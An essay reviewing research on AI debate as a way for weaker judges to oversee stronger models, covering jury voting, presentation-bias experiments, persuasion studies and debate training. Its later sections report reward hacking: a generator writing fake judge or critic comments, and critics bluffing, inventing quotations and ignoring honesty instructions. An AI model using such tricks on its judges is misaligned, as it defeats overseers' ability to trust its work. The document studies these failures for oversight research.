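The appeal of a jury goes back to a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

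*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.61 this comes to 66%, and it rises with more judges. At *p* = 0.40 it is 35%, so voting lowers accuracy when judges tend to be wrong.

Systematic errors break the assumption that judges err independently. Suppose one judge favours long arguments, another a confident tone, and a third familiar conclusions. A debater who has learned to write at length will gain one vote. If all three judges favour length, the debater will gain all three votes, and adding more judges with the same bias does not help. A jury therefore protects against judge hacking to the extent that its members have different weaknesses.

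Carro and colleagues formed panels by grouping verdicts that people had given individually after reading a debate. Under simple majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. When votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the experiment. These percentages are consistent with 72 panels, which would give the 65.3% a confidence interval of about 54% to 76%, entirely above chance. Most of the rise came from the debates, since individual judges had reached about 61%. Weighted voting added perhaps four points to that, slightly less than Condorcet's formula would predict for independent judges.

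Real discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, two to four people talked for three to ten minutes while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute. They were right 63.0% of the time before they talked and 62.2% afterwards, which is consistent with one fewer correct answer among 127 people. In another condition, each person exchanged short messages with two models instructed to defend opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

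Discussion could do harm in panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies. The researchers gave some copies a true general belief and others a false one, so that every panel had a majority and a minority. After three rounds of discussion among three judges, 25% of minority judges had changed their answer, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and group accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Minority judges with the correct belief were more confident than those with the false one, yet they gave in somewhat more often. The evidence for this last difference is weak, because it was not significant after controlling for each side's confidence.

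### What this means for an ideal of discussion

These panels formally met several of Habermas's conditions. Every judge had the same number of turns, none could silence another, and the researchers varied the order in which the arguments appeared. The minority judge still gave in to the majority. Disagreement from two people who have studied the same debate independently can be a reason to think again, even though it is not itself an argument, because they may have seen something you missed. But two copies of one model, given the same instruction about what to believe, are hardly more informative than one, so the minority judge gave their agreement far more weight than it deserved.

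The damage was greatest where the rules required consensus. Habermas did not regard an imposed agreement as an agreement, so it would be unfair to count the failure of forced consensus against his theory.

A Habermasian would find the human discussions harder to explain away. People spoke freely, with someone there to encourage them, and were no more accurate afterwards. They may not have had enough time. They had also just read three rounds of argument for each answer, so the debate may already have covered most of what they would have discussed. Neither explanation suggests that discussion would have improved verdicts much in the time a practical system could allow.

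Habermas wanted accuracy from discussion, but he also expected it to give participants reasons they could defend to one another, which the experiments did not measure. A vote provides no reasons, so a judge who is outvoted learns only that the others disagreed. On this evidence, a developer who wants only correct verdicts would do better to collect separate votes and skip the meeting. The developer has a reason to hold a meeting if they also want verdicts that somebody can explain and challenge, but the judges should probably vote first, before they can influence one another.

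Discussion did help in one case, raising accuracy from 58% to 64% when the panels contained seven judges drawn from different models, with different demographic profiles in their instructions. In these panels, minority judges with a false belief gave way 28% of the time, compared with 11% for those with a true belief, as one would hope if the better arguments were persuading them. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the profiles together, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. None of their debaters was trained against a jury, and one that was might find whatever weaknesses the jurors still share.

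## Experiments that change the presentation and keep the evidence

The experiments described so far can't isolate the effect of style. A more direct test shows one version of a debate to some judges and a second version to others. Both versions contain the same facts, but one debater argues in a different manner. If the verdicts differ, the difference is a presentation effect, meaning that it comes from order, length or style and not from the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of this kind with human judges.

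### Four mysteries and four styles

The researchers used four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a dinner party. One debater accuses the thief, Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet. The other accuses an innocent guest, Colonel Barrow, whose suit has large pockets. Judges read the debate but not the story.

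Each debate had six turns. The debaters first described the case, each choosing facts that suited their side, then made their accusations, and finally rebutted each other. They could interpret the facts but not invent any. For each story, the researchers generated one plain debate, then had a model rewrite one debater's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles.

In the anchoring style, the debater picks one fact from the opening and measures everything else against it. In the fallacy style, the debater uses a standard error of reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a distorted version of the opponent's claim. In the jargon style, the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic vocabulary, calling a witness's small mistake about the time a "localized temporal inconsistency." In the length style, the debater says more and adds a second reason for the accusation.

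The researchers gave each style to the debater with the correct answer in half of the rewritten debates and to the debater with the incorrect answer in the other half, with two wordings of each version. Four stories, four styles, two sides and two wordings make 64 styled debates, and the four plain ones bring the total to 68. The researchers recruited 400 people online and excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate, with a small bonus for a correct verdict.

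### How far the verdicts moved

On average, the styles moved verdicts towards the styled side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Liu and colleagues estimated this with a logistic model, which works with odds so that no predicted probability can fall below 0 or exceed 1. If *p* is the probability that a judge picks the first speaker, then:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β*x*

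Here *x* is 1 if the first speaker has the style, −1 if the second speaker has it, and 0 in a plain debate. The constant α covers whatever else favours the first speaker, and β is the effect of the style. The reported shift is half the difference between *p* when the first speaker has the style and *p* when the second speaker has it.

The arithmetic is simplest if judges of plain debates split evenly, so that α is 0. A shift of 8.6 points then means judges pick the styled side 58.6% of the time. The odds are 0.586 to 0.414, or about 1.42 to 1, and β is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.35.

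The real judges split unevenly. The fitted values, 0.45 for α and 0.37 for β, give the predictions in the last column.

| Who had the style | Judges | Picked the first speaker | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

The 8.6 points are half of the 17.2-point difference between the last two rows. Compared with the plain debates, the style gave the first speaker no advantage and the second speaker about 21 points. Only 72 judges saw plain debates, so chance could explain this imbalance. But the data give little support to the model's assumption that a style helps both speakers equally.

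The styles barely changed overall accuracy, which was about 51% with or without them, because they supported correct and incorrect answers equally often. But the published figures imply that judges were right in roughly 60% of debates when the correct side used the style and 43% when the incorrect side did. If both debaters used the style, the effects might cancel out. A debater who used it alone would win more often whether or not they were right, and so would have a reason to adopt it.

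### Whether the evidence really stayed the same

None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect alone. The estimates were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, each based on 72 to 76 judges. Liu and colleagues found no evidence that the styles differed in strength. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of the four together but not to identify which of them produced it.

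This matters because the styles influence judges in different ways. A longer argument that adds a second reason contains more evidence, so a judge who finds it more convincing may be judging sensibly. One judge read a version in which the debater accusing Colonel Barrow had the length style, and sided with that debater because of the colonel's large pockets. The pockets were part of the second reason the researchers had prepared against the colonel, which the plain version was not supposed to argue. A fallacy is a bad argument, but a judge who falls for one has still responded to an argument.

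Jargon and anchoring come closest to changing presentation alone. Their average effect is 8.2 points, with an interval of roughly 0.4 to 16 if we treat the two estimates as independent. This is some evidence that wording and emphasis affect human verdicts when the facts and inferences stay the same, but it is much weaker than the evidence for the headline result.

The design also left out the main protection that debate is supposed to offer, which is an opponent who can reply. When the researchers rewrote one debater's turns, they kept the opponent's turns from the plain debate, so the opponent never pointed out the false dilemma, translated the jargon or answered the extra reason. The experiment therefore measured how judges respond to a style that goes unchallenged, as it might if the opponent ran out of words or did not notice it. An opponent who could reply might reduce the effect, or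 might waste a turn objecting to the vocabulary.

### Speaking first

Speaking order seems to have mattered more than any of the styles. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater with the correct answer spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

Liu and colleagues describe the order as balanced, because the correct side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. But the order never changed within a story, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the correct side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two, which may have been harder. Even if order had no effect, there would be a one-in-six chance that the correct side spoke first in both of the easiest stories.

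Readers' votes make this explanation less likely. The stories come from a website where people read the full story and vote on who is guilty. Of the votes for the two suspects in each debate, the real culprit received 84% and 53% in the first pair of stories and 58% and 86% in the second, so readers evidently found the two pairs about equally hard.

The researchers also showed the plain debates to six language models. The models picked the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, compared with 51 of 72 for people. If the evidence in the debates had strongly favoured the first speaker, the models should have leaned the same way. They favoured the second speaker instead, as did a model judge in the earlier *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*.

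People therefore probably favour the first speaker in debates like these, by an unknown amount. The judges had not read the story, so the first speaker's opening also introduced them to the case, and they may have fitted everything afterwards into that account. Running each story in both orders would settle the question. Until then, developers can have the debaters write simultaneously or show different judges different orders. They should not rely on a model judge to measure the problem, because it may favour the second speaker instead.

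### Judges who noticed the style

After giving a verdict, judges answered questions about whether either debater had argued in a biased way. In styled debates, 55% reported noticing something, but so did 49% of the judges of plain debates, where neither side was styled. Only 30% of judges correctly named the styled side, and 11% named both the side and the style.

Of those who named the styled side, 48% had chosen it, compared with 63% of the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a bias may lead people to discount the argument. But the questions came after the verdict, so judges who had already rejected a debater may have been readier to call that debater biased. Warning only some judges beforehand would separate the two explanations.

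Spotting the style did not make judges more accurate: 52% of those who identified the styled side judged correctly, compared with 51% of the rest. This is expected if the style appears equally often on the correct and incorrect sides, because distrusting it then counts against both equally. People who said they were familiar with the relevant bias chose the styled side as often as everyone else.

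Judges' confidence didn't indicate accuracy either. Judges who gave one of the two highest ratings on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to have followed the style. Judges' calibration was reassuring in the experiments with hidden stories, but this experiment lacks that reassurance. The styles may not have caused the false confidence, though, because judges had little solid evidence in any of these debates.

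The judges' own explanations suggest that better evidence might help. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of the difference came from the necklace story, where 29 of 34 judges who cited physical evidence such as the heel marks were right, compared with only 4 of 16 who cited something else. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. In styled debates, 31 of the 45 judges who relied on physical evidence still sided with the styled debater.

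### How far the result applies

The effect was probably larger than it would be in an ordinary debate, partly because the researchers kept regenerating each styled debate until at least one of the six model judges had moved towards the styled side and none had moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of styles that had already worked on a model, and typical jargon or long-windedness might have less effect. The selection is still somewhat realistic, because a debater who trains to win also keeps whatever works.

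The judges were also unusually easy to sway, because the debates left them close to chance. Suppose judges would be right 88% of the time without any styling, as they were in the debates of Khan and colleagues, and that a style has the same β of 0.35. Under the logistic model, their accuracy would fall to 84% if the incorrect side used the style and rise to 91% if the correct side did. Nobody has tested whether β would stay the same when judges can read verified quotations. If it did, good evidence would shrink the presentation effect without removing it.

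The experiment used one kind of question and four stories. Because the researchers told the models which styles to use, the experiment shows that human judges can be vulnerable to those styles, but not whether debaters would discover them through training.

### A language model against experienced debaters

If style moved verdicts strongly, a debater with better style and equally good content should win clearly more than half the time. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports figures on this from 100 six-turn debates between Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. They chose a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions.

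The model generally scored higher than people on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. The two were equal on most dimensions of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing the arguments were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score.

The side with better presentation had an almost even record, which suggests that these raters did not give presentation much weight, but the evidence is weak. With 100 debates, the margin of error on the win rate is at least 4 points and could be close to 10, which could hide an effect like the one in the detective debates. The people may also have had strengths that made up for their plainer style, and raters who had just picked a winner may have adjusted their other scores to match.

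The raters' opinions tended to shift towards the side they thought had won, whether the model or the person. Oxford-style motions have no answer key, so the experiment cannot show whether these shifts brought the raters closer to the truth.

### The same debate with a different label

Presentation includes what an audience knows about the speaker. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. The models were of the GPT-4 generation, and some followed dialogue rules designed for educational debates. The researchers turned the transcripts into audio with two similar male voices, so that neither typing nor accent would reveal whether a speaker was a person or a model.

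Fifteen people listened in three groups of five. Listeners who did not know that AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew that at least one speaker was an AI but not which, and 35% for those who knew exactly which speakers were AIs. All three groups heard the same words, so knowing that AI was involved probably affected how listeners received them. But with five listeners per group, a few unusually stubborn or agreeable people could account for much of the gap.

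Listeners who knew about the AI often said that knowing had not affected their choice of winner. If they were mistaken, judges' accounts of what persuaded them should be treated with some caution, including those in the experiments with hidden stories. The label may also have improved the listeners' judgement, because they were more critical of the models' arguments. The experiment has no correct answers, so it can't show whether the extra criticism was deserved.

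De Wynter and Yuan then asked whether models understand the debates they can win. Five professional annotators marked whether each argument in the transcripts had reasons, whether those reasons were relevant and whether they supported the conclusion. Four other models did the same task. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.86 on these questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question. The models also often named as winner the side whose arguments they had scored lower.

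The researchers conclude that an agent can argue persuasively without knowing what it is talking about, but their evidence does not fully support this. The models that marked the arguments were not the ones that had debated, so no single model both persuaded people and failed the test. Poor performance on a marking scheme is also a narrow measure of comprehension, and the human annotators' agreement on who had won was only 0.41. Newer models may do much better.

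Even on the weaker conclusion, a fluent argument is not good evidence that its author could explain or defend it if challenged, though people ordinarily assume this about one another. A judge can test it only if the judge or the opponent asks the right questions.

### Dense facts in one-sided persuasion

Much larger experiments have measured which kinds of argument persuade people when nobody argues back. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models tried to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on political issues. The researchers told the models to use various strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Telling them to present facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be persuasive.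 Strategies that produced more checkable claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim.

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford (2025) welcomes this as good news for human rationality, because people seem to respond more to evidence and argument than to psychological tricks. The accuracy figures complicate his reading, because although 81% of the claims overall were rated accurate in fact-checking, the instruction to use facts made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% with the others.

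False claims did not seem to persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that models that try to say a lot may run out of reliable facts and use weaker material.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that people were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with the other person's sense that the persuader had lied (r = 0.05). Newer models in these experiments were 4.6 points more persuasive than 56 elite competitive debaters, and wrote 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed,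 its advantage over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero.

That restriction also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, so it changed the evidence along with the presentation. The researchers cannot say why more claims persuade. Each claim might add some weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case without considering each one. Only this last possibility would be a presentation effect.

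Equal word limits in an AI debate prevent one side from writing more than the other. But a debater can still fill its limit with short assertions, and correcting a false claim often takes more words than making one. The opponent would then have to choose which claims to answer, and the judge might treat the unanswered ones as conceded.

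## What training to win does to the arguments

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but the model debaters in the experiments with human judges were finished models instructed to debate. Training rewards a model whenever the judge favours it and adjusts the model's weights to make the winning text more likely. Over many thousands of debates, a trick that the model would rarely have produced before training can become common.

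Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so the judges in the experiments below are all language models. These experiments can show whether rewarding debaters for winning leads them to exploit a judge's systematic errors, and whether an opponent prevents it, but not which tricks would work on people. One habit that training produced was writing comments in the judge's name, which a person would probably notice. People can also learn to recognize a trick, whereas these judges did not learn during training, so the same trick could keep working on them indefinitely.

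### When the judge can see everything

In mathematics or programming, the judge may be unable to solve a problem even when it can read the same problem as the debaters, which leaves a capability gap without an information gap. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with and without an information gap, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. On text questions with no hidden evidence, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate than without it, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. GPT-3.5 did better with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.

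Debate beat consultancy on these questions, but the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. More persuasive debaters led to slightly more accurate verdicts, mainly on questions with hidden evidence. More encouragingly, when a debater or consultant defended a wrong answer that it would have chosen itself, judges noticed the error much more often if there was an opponent. This matters for training because a judge who approves a model's mistakes reinforces them.

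*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that an opponent helps when it can assess a solution better than the judge can alone. In its experiments, a proposer solves a programming or logic problem, a critic from the same model says whether it agrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. Debate improved the judge's verdicts over open consultancy, which has no critic, in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, while in the other two it had no clear advantage.

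The judges also used the critic differently. In the three successful pairings they usually worked through the problem themselves, while in the other two they tended to summarise what each side had said. When OpenAI's gpt-oss models played all the roles, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those reached with one. Since the pairings with better critics also had more careful judges, five pairings are too few to show whether the critic or the judge mattered.

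Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics as a subject. Debate now raised judge accuracy significantly in five of eight combinations of models and subject, by between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points. But the judges tended to go wrong when the critic did. For one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because questions the critic gets wrong are likely to be hard for the judge too. Elasky and colleagues still suspect that much of the judges' behaviour was "rubber stamping", even though the judges were instructed to check the solution themselves.

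If so, debate helped these judges largely by giving them a better opinion to adopt, much as people may have deferred to a model in the experiment that Recchia and colleagues reanalysed. Two other features suggest the same thing. All of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and none from later rounds of rebuttal. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, and one reader objected that the arrangement was a grader with some extra help rather than an adversarial debate.

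### Training against a judge that never changes

None of those models trained on the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, reports an experiment in which the models did. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings. Reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the task better, and judge hacking is one form of it. The researchers used competition mathematics because they could check the final answers. They kept the correct answers out of debate training and used them only to measure its effects.

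A single Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to write solutions as the generator and to argue against them as the critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both texts and judged whether the final answer was correct. It judged each exchange eight times. The generator's reward was its share of the eight votes, and the critic's was the remaining share. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The generator began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

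This format avoids one problem with assigned sides. The generator chooses its own answer, so it never has to defend one it judges to be false, and only the critic has a fixed position.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model without a critic, so that the judge saw only the solution. They also trained it directly on the verified answers, which gave an approximate upper limit. They measured judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares verdicts with the truth:

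MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and TN the number of incorrect ones it rejects. FP is the number of incorrect solutions it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose a generator writes 100 solutions and 70 are correct. If the judge accepts 63 of the correct ones and 6 of the incorrect ones, the coefficient is about 0.69. The generator then learns to sound more convincing but gets no better at mathematics, and the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 24 incorrect ones. The generator now wins 93 times instead of 69, so the training looks successful if you see only the reward, but the coefficient has dropped to about 0.33.

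This is roughly what happened to the model that trained without a critic. Its reward kept rising, but the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth, and the share of correct solutions rose to a peak and then fell. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and the model's accuracy levelled off near its peak. The best accuracy on problems kept out of training was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% with verified answers. The share of the gap that debate closed was therefore:

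(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

The 45% corresponds to only two percentage points. It also rests on three training runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with verified answers. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. It matters more that accuracy did not decline after that peak, because on a task with no answer key, a developer cannot see the peak and so cannot stop training there.

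### What the models learned to write

Without a critic, the generator began writing comments presented as coming from the judge or an absent critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The generator also relied on shortcuts, used an authoritative tone, and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

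One of these solutions concerns a secretary who receives letters 1 to 9 in order and always types the one on top of the pile. At lunch, a colleague learns only that the secretary has typed letter 8, and the problem is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The generator assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, which gives 128. But the secretary may have typed it already, or may receive it after typing some of the others, so the correct number is 704. The generator included in its solution an imagined review in which the critic found no flaws, and labeled the answer an "Easy win." The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language, but it repeated the reasoning and accepted the answer.

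With a real critic, the generator did not develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped or failed to justify. It also learned to quibble about wording, for example by asking whether the numbers in a problem were real or complex, which occasionally won votes but rarely a majority.

In one debate, the generator found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a certain sum could reach its lower bound. The critic pointed out, within a 100-word limit, that no three positive numbers would give that sum. The judge did the algebra and agreed. In another debate, the generator had solved the problem correctly, but the critic accused it of contradicting itself. The judge checked the calculation and rejected the objection. The judge decided both debates on the mathematics, even though the critic had an incentive to attack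 whether or not the solution was correct.

That incentive also overrode the critic's instructions. In most runs, the researchers told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and to confirm a solution if it was correct. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved like a critic told to argue against every solution. Habermas's rule that speakers assert only what they believe is evidently hard to enforce by instruction if the reward depends only on winning.

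The effect of dishonest instructions also faded. When the researchers told the generator to deceive the judge with a wrong answer, its accuracy started much lower but eventually reached about the same peak as before. They suggest that it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate mistake. This supports the hope that a liar is at a disadvantage, although a model told to lie is a much milder test than one that has learned to deceive habitually.

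### Why persuasion is easy to learn

Persuading the judge seems to have been easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from verified answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had trained on. The gap was smaller for the model that learned from the judge's verdicts. Their explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If a trick works on a few problems, a model could therefore learn to use it everywhere.

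Convincing the judge of the truth was harder. In a separate test, the researchers gave the critic the correct verdicts during training. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, and having the better argument does not help much with either kind of judge.

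Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, describes a related failure in training without reference answers. Such training assumes that when a model is shown an answer, its verdict reflects whether the answer is correct. Zhou argues that this assumption fails structurally, not just occasionally.

In another part of the Google DeepMind work, the judge chose between two solutions to the same problem, and the generator learned to exploit it even faster. Preliminary runs with a critic that did not train alongside the generator did no better than runs without a critic. On this evidence, the benefit came from an opponent that criticised the solution and kept adapting. However, the researchers also review other work that selected arguments without training the models, where improving the critic added little.

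The judge's own ability still mattered. When the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, the critic turned to bluffing. It easily swayed the judge by inventing quotations, claiming that the generator had misread the problem, and writing in capitals. Letting the generator reply made the verdicts more reliable, and the generator became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. But this did not make either side argue the way one would want, and the generator's replies also used capitals and accusations.

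### Critics that won by writing more

These results depended on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words for each critique. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. The generator's accuracy then collapsed, according to a commentary that members of the same team wrote on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

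Arnesen and colleagues had expected better debaters to produce better verdicts as long as their skill at refuting kept pace with their skill at arguing. In these runs, the critic, whose job was to refute, became too strong relative to the generator. The commentary attributes this to speaking order, since the critic can fit its attack to a solution it has read, while the generator has to prepare for any attack. People may also give weight to length, though the detective-story experiment gives only weak evidence of that.

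With the word limit, the critic did not win every time, but its manner improved little. At 150 words, it used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, although the generator's accuracy held up. The commentary describes critiques that insisted a solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

The team can tolerate some of this because it intends to keep only the generator's first solution, and nobody reads the critic's text after training. The commentary compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt, and accepts that the critic may lie, provided the generator learns to give correct answers. This goal differs from helping a judge reach a well-founded verdict. A judge who rejects a correct solution because of a bluff has made a mistake, but the generator may still learn from it to write a solution that is harder to attack.

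### An experiment in which the critics kept bluffing

The Google DeepMind researchers compare their results with a concurrent experiment that also used competition mathematics and a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy rose during debate training in that experiment too, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. This happened because the critic had learned to make harsh objections that would fit almost any solution, such as saying that it was not a complete proof. In debates with a second round, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

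A model could learn mathematics from a judge that was getting worse, probably because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that earn more reward than average. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. Most correct solutions lose, but on average they still earn four times as much reward as incorrect ones, so training favors solving the problem correctly. If the critic becomes so dominant that the judge accepts almost nothing, the difference disappears and the generator can't learn from the verdicts. That could be why accuracy collapsed in the Google DeepMind runs without word limits.

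The Google DeepMind researchers attribute the contrast mainly to the difficulty of the task. The other model, a version of Qwen3, had nearly mastered its easier set of problems before training and could already judge solutions well. The experimenters therefore capped its reasoning at 768 tokens, or word fragments, to leave it room to improve. If most solutions are correct and the critic can already spot the real errors, it gains little from getting better at mathematics, but it can still win more often by making correct solutions look wrong. The Google DeepMind critic had more real errors to find, because about a quarter of the solutions were incorrect even when the generator was at its best.

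The length of the critiques may be just as important. In the other experiment they could run to several hundred words, and the Google DeepMind critic also overwhelmed the judge when it had no word limit. The two experiments also used different models, judges and training methods, and nobody has yet changed these one at a time. In both experiments, critics learned to bluff when they had room and the judge let them, though this spoiled the verdicts to different degrees.

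### A limit on rhetoric is also a limit on argument

The word limits are relevant to Habermas's requirement of equal opportunities to contribute. They applied to critiques and replies but not to the original solution, so they did not make the two sides equal in length. Equal lengths might not have been fairer, because the critic speaks second and needs to find only one flaw, while the generator has to get every step right. Restricting the critic more heavily may have brought the two closer to an equal chance of being heard.

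A length limit shortens good arguments as well as bad ones, and may even favour the bad ones. Suppose a critic can invent an error in 20 words but would need 200 to explain a real and subtle one. A 150-word limit leaves room for the invented error but not for the full explanation of the real one. The Google DeepMind researchers acknowledge that their limits could keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly, but they did not measure how often this happened. In competition mathematics, a single false step often invalidates a solution, and a critic can usually identify it briefly. Objections to a research plan, or to the record of an AI agent's work on a long task, could take far more words.

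The limit addresses one fault in Habermas's terms, since something other than the better reasons moved the judge without it, but it may also prevent a participant from making a relevant objection in full. A rule aimed more precisely at rhetoric, such as a penalty for writing in capitals, would leave more space for argument, but the critic could look for a trick the rule did not cover.

The researchers also suggest using judges strong enough to read long critiques without being misled by their length. The critic could then use as many words as it needed, and padding would not help it win. But debate is meant for cases where the judge is weaker than the debaters, and a developer who wants people to have the final say cannot simply replace them with stronger judges.

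## Whether a gap in knowledge and ability between debater and judge is coercion

If people keep the final say, they will be judging debaters that know more and reason better than they do. Irving and colleagues designed debate for this situation, so the gap alone can't count against the method. Whether the gap amounts to coercion depends partly on what the debaters are better at.

### Four gaps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer objects to one step, which calls a function from an outside library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system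 runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

The debaters have an information advantage if they can open files that the judge cannot. They have a reasoning advantage if the judge can read every line but cannot work out what the lines do together. They have an advantage in arguing skill if they can argue for either side so convincingly that the judge cannot see through it. The debaters may also be unequal to each other, for example if the reviewer is too weak to notice the author's mistake.

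Researchers have tested the information gap most thoroughly by hiding a story from human judges. They have tested the reasoning gap mainly with model judges, on code, logic and mathematics, and debate helped only some of those judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, people judged debates about unfamiliar technologies and faced a mixture of the two gaps. Carro and colleagues inferred the debaters' greater ability from general benchmarks, so the advantage could have come from knowledge, reasoning or fluency.

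Khan and colleagues used model judges and made both debaters more persuasive at once, while Liu and colleagues used human judges and changed one debater's style. None of these experiments deliberately made one debater more capable than the other to see how human judges' accuracy would change. The closest evidence comes from Google DeepMind's training runs without word limits, in which the critic overwhelmed the generator and the generator's accuracy collapsed.

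### Why a gap need not be coercive

Habermas's symmetry conditions require equal chances to speak, question and object, but not equal ability. In the software example, the judge has far less knowledge and ability than either debater but still decides for a reason the judge can check. Finding that reason took the reviewer's expertise, but the version number would count just as much if a beginner had pointed it out. Experts and laypeople often reason together this way, because recognising a good reason usually takes less ability than finding one. A patient who could never have diagnosed a fracture may see it at once when a doctor points to it on an X-ray.

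Some evidence suggests that weaker judges can use a stronger critic selectively. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that, in the three pairings where debate worked, adding a critic made judges 7.3 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. If the critic had simply overpowered these judges, they should have rejected more correct solutions too.

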